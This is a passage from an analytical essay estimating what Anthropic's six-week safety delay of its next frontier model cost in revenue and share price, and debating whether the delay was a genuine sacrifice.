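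Counting this as two delays would credit Anthropic with twice the restraint it showed. Anthropic made the decision by October 26, before it had sold any shares to the public, so the proceeds of the listing can't explain it. Its executives were about to ask investors for a record sum, yet they chose to delay the next model and disclosed the delay in the document that investors would read. The law required them to disclose a material risk, but it didn't require them to delay the model.

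In that prospectus, the company warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". NDTV reports that it also warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals. These are among many warnings in about 94 pages of risk factors. thezvi thought the prospectus played down the company's willingness to pay for safety, which would make sense in a document meant to sell shares.

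### The price of six weeks

Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Six weeks at that rate is

$81 billion × 6 ÷ 52 ≈ $9.3 billion

This figure is a rough estimate of what the delay cost, and it could be too high or too low. It would equal the actual loss if Anthropic's revenue had stopped completely for six weeks, but existing Claude models kept selling, and Anthropic released two new ones, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9. The delayed model hadn't started pretraining, so it wouldn't have earned anything in November or December even without the delay. Revenue also isn't profit, and a delay can free chips for customers who are waiting.

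The loss could still exceed $9.3 billion, because Anthropic is growing so fast. Its annual rate of revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October alone. Suppose that future growth depends on new models and that each arrives six weeks, or about 1.4 months, later than planned. Anthropic's revenue then follows the same path as before but 1.4 months behind, until it catches up. A simple estimate is

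lost revenue = monthly growth in the annual rate × months of delay × share of growth that depends on the delayed model × years until the lab catches up

With growth of $10 billion a month, the estimates in billions of dollars are:

| Share of growth that depends on the model | Catches up in six months | Catches up in a year | Catches up in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.7 | 3.5 | 10 |
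| All of it | 7 | 14 | 41 |

Nobody outside Anthropic knows which row or column is right, and the growth figure is also uncertain. The brokerage GF Securities expected the annual rate to reach about $89 billion in December, according to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German article for investors. If that refers to the end of the month, it implies growth of about $4 billion a month. But Mint reports that an attendee at Anthropic's investor day in October said the company expected $110 billion by the end of the year, which would require growth of more than $14 billion a month. If all growth depended on the model and Anthropic took a year to catch up, the loss would be roughly $6 billion at the lower growth rate and $20 billion at the higher one.

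Anthropic could easily afford most of these losses. At the end of September it had about $61 billion left after subtracting a year of promised payments and counting no revenue. With the $9.3 billion yardstick, the cover ratio is about 6.6. Even the $41 billion loss in the corner of the table is less than $61 billion, but it would build up over three years in which Anthropic's bills are also growing. The company expects about half of its $900.9 billion in commitments to fall due by the end of 2030, according to NDTV Profit. A delay that set its growth back by a few months every year would be much harder to bear than a single six-week delay.

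The yardstick leaves out Anthropic's hold on releases. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, while Tech Trenches describes a hold on some newer models. A finished model could be earning money now, so the hold may cost more than the delay in training. Estimating that cost would require knowing which models the hold covers and when Anthropic had planned to release them.

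### The share price on November 30

Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on the day of the announcement, up 15.9%, according to ABC News. Early in the day the gain was smaller. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) puts it at about 7% at the open, and HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* cites a Financial Times figure of 8%, with the price at $99.

The rise doesn't show that investors reward caution, because other events that day could also have raised the share price. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close, so funds that track them had to buy the shares. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) also mentions speculation that November's revenue had beaten expectations and reports of a coming announcement about encryption. The rise followed two days of gains, and the shares had traded as low as $73.85 less than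 a week before. On December 1 they fell slightly.

A delay of more than a month had also been public knowledge since October 26, before any investor paid for shares in the listing. On November 30 investors learned that the delay would last at least six weeks. They also learned about the hold on releases, a set of proposed laws and many details about staffing. The price could respond only to what was new, so its movement doesn't show how investors judged the delay as a whole.

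The cost might not have been visible even on a quiet trading day. Anthropic's market value rose by about $190 billion, from about $1.23 trillion on the previous trading day to nearly $1.42 trillion. A loss of $9.3 billion would be less than 0.8% of the earlier value, which is impossible to pick out in shares that can move by 16% in a day.

The share price is evidence against the claim that shareholders would abandon a lab that announced a six-week delay. Whatever made the shares rise on November 30, the announcement didn't cause a collapse. Some investors may even have welcomed it. The Straits Times reported that higher interest rates had made investors more anxious to see profits soon, and a lab that starts a training run later may also spend the money later. That would give investors a reason to tolerate this delay, but it wouldn't make them as patient with a lab that held back a finished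 product.

### Is six weeks a small delay?

Amodei called the delay "very substantial". He argued that the gap between the top American labs seldom exceeds a few months, and that their lead over China's labs is usually no longer than six to 12 months. On those figures, a six-week delay equals half of a three-month lead over an American rival and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. The delay was also one-sided, since Google kept releasing Gemini models that autumn.

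Another way to judge the size of the delay is by Anthropic's pace of progress. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that studied the company from the inside, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025. But the delay is also easier to absorb, because a lab working twice as fast makes as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it once would have made in 92.

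Tech Trenches replies that the delay is small and that nobody can check it. Outsiders never saw the original November date, they won't see when pretraining begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing the products that bring in money. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

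The point about checking is the stronger of the two. Training runs slip for ordinary reasons. Anthropic was short of chips that autumn and expected more in December, so it might have started late in any case. This hasn't been reported, but if it's true, Anthropic gave up little by delaying, and the delay resembles OpenAI's postponed listing. Some of Anthropic's other actions are harder to explain that way. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. The second group is about 2% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, and a larger share of those who can train a frontier model. In moving them, Anthropic was using recoverable slack and gave up something that it wouldn't have given up by starting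 late alone.

In the same essay, Amodei claimed more broadly that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has no real choice. The dropped pledge and the November delay fit that description fairly well.

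If the critics are right that Anthropic lost almost nothing by waiting six weeks, its claim to have made a sacrifice is weaker, but so is any claim that it couldn't have waited longer. If the delay was a serious concession, as Amodei holds, Anthropic deserves more credit for it, and its controllers might not have accepted a delay of six months.

The waiting periods in the essay suggest how long Anthropic is willing to wait when its rivals don't have to. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable successors, with safety work exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. Kaplan's reason from February can explain the gap, because a law would also hold back Anthropic's American rivals. The gap isn't due to a lack of money, since the company could pay for another two months. Anthropic describes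 the 14 days as an experiment, so it may lengthen them.

Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but he added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded it couldn't build AI safely. This promise is looser than the one the company dropped in February, and thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would reach that conclusion. A nearer test comes in January, because Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if the safeguards weren't good enough by then. The extra SpaceX chips should have arrived by that point, so a chip shortage would be a poor explanation for waiting longer, and each further week could hurt Anthropic more if a rival released a new model.
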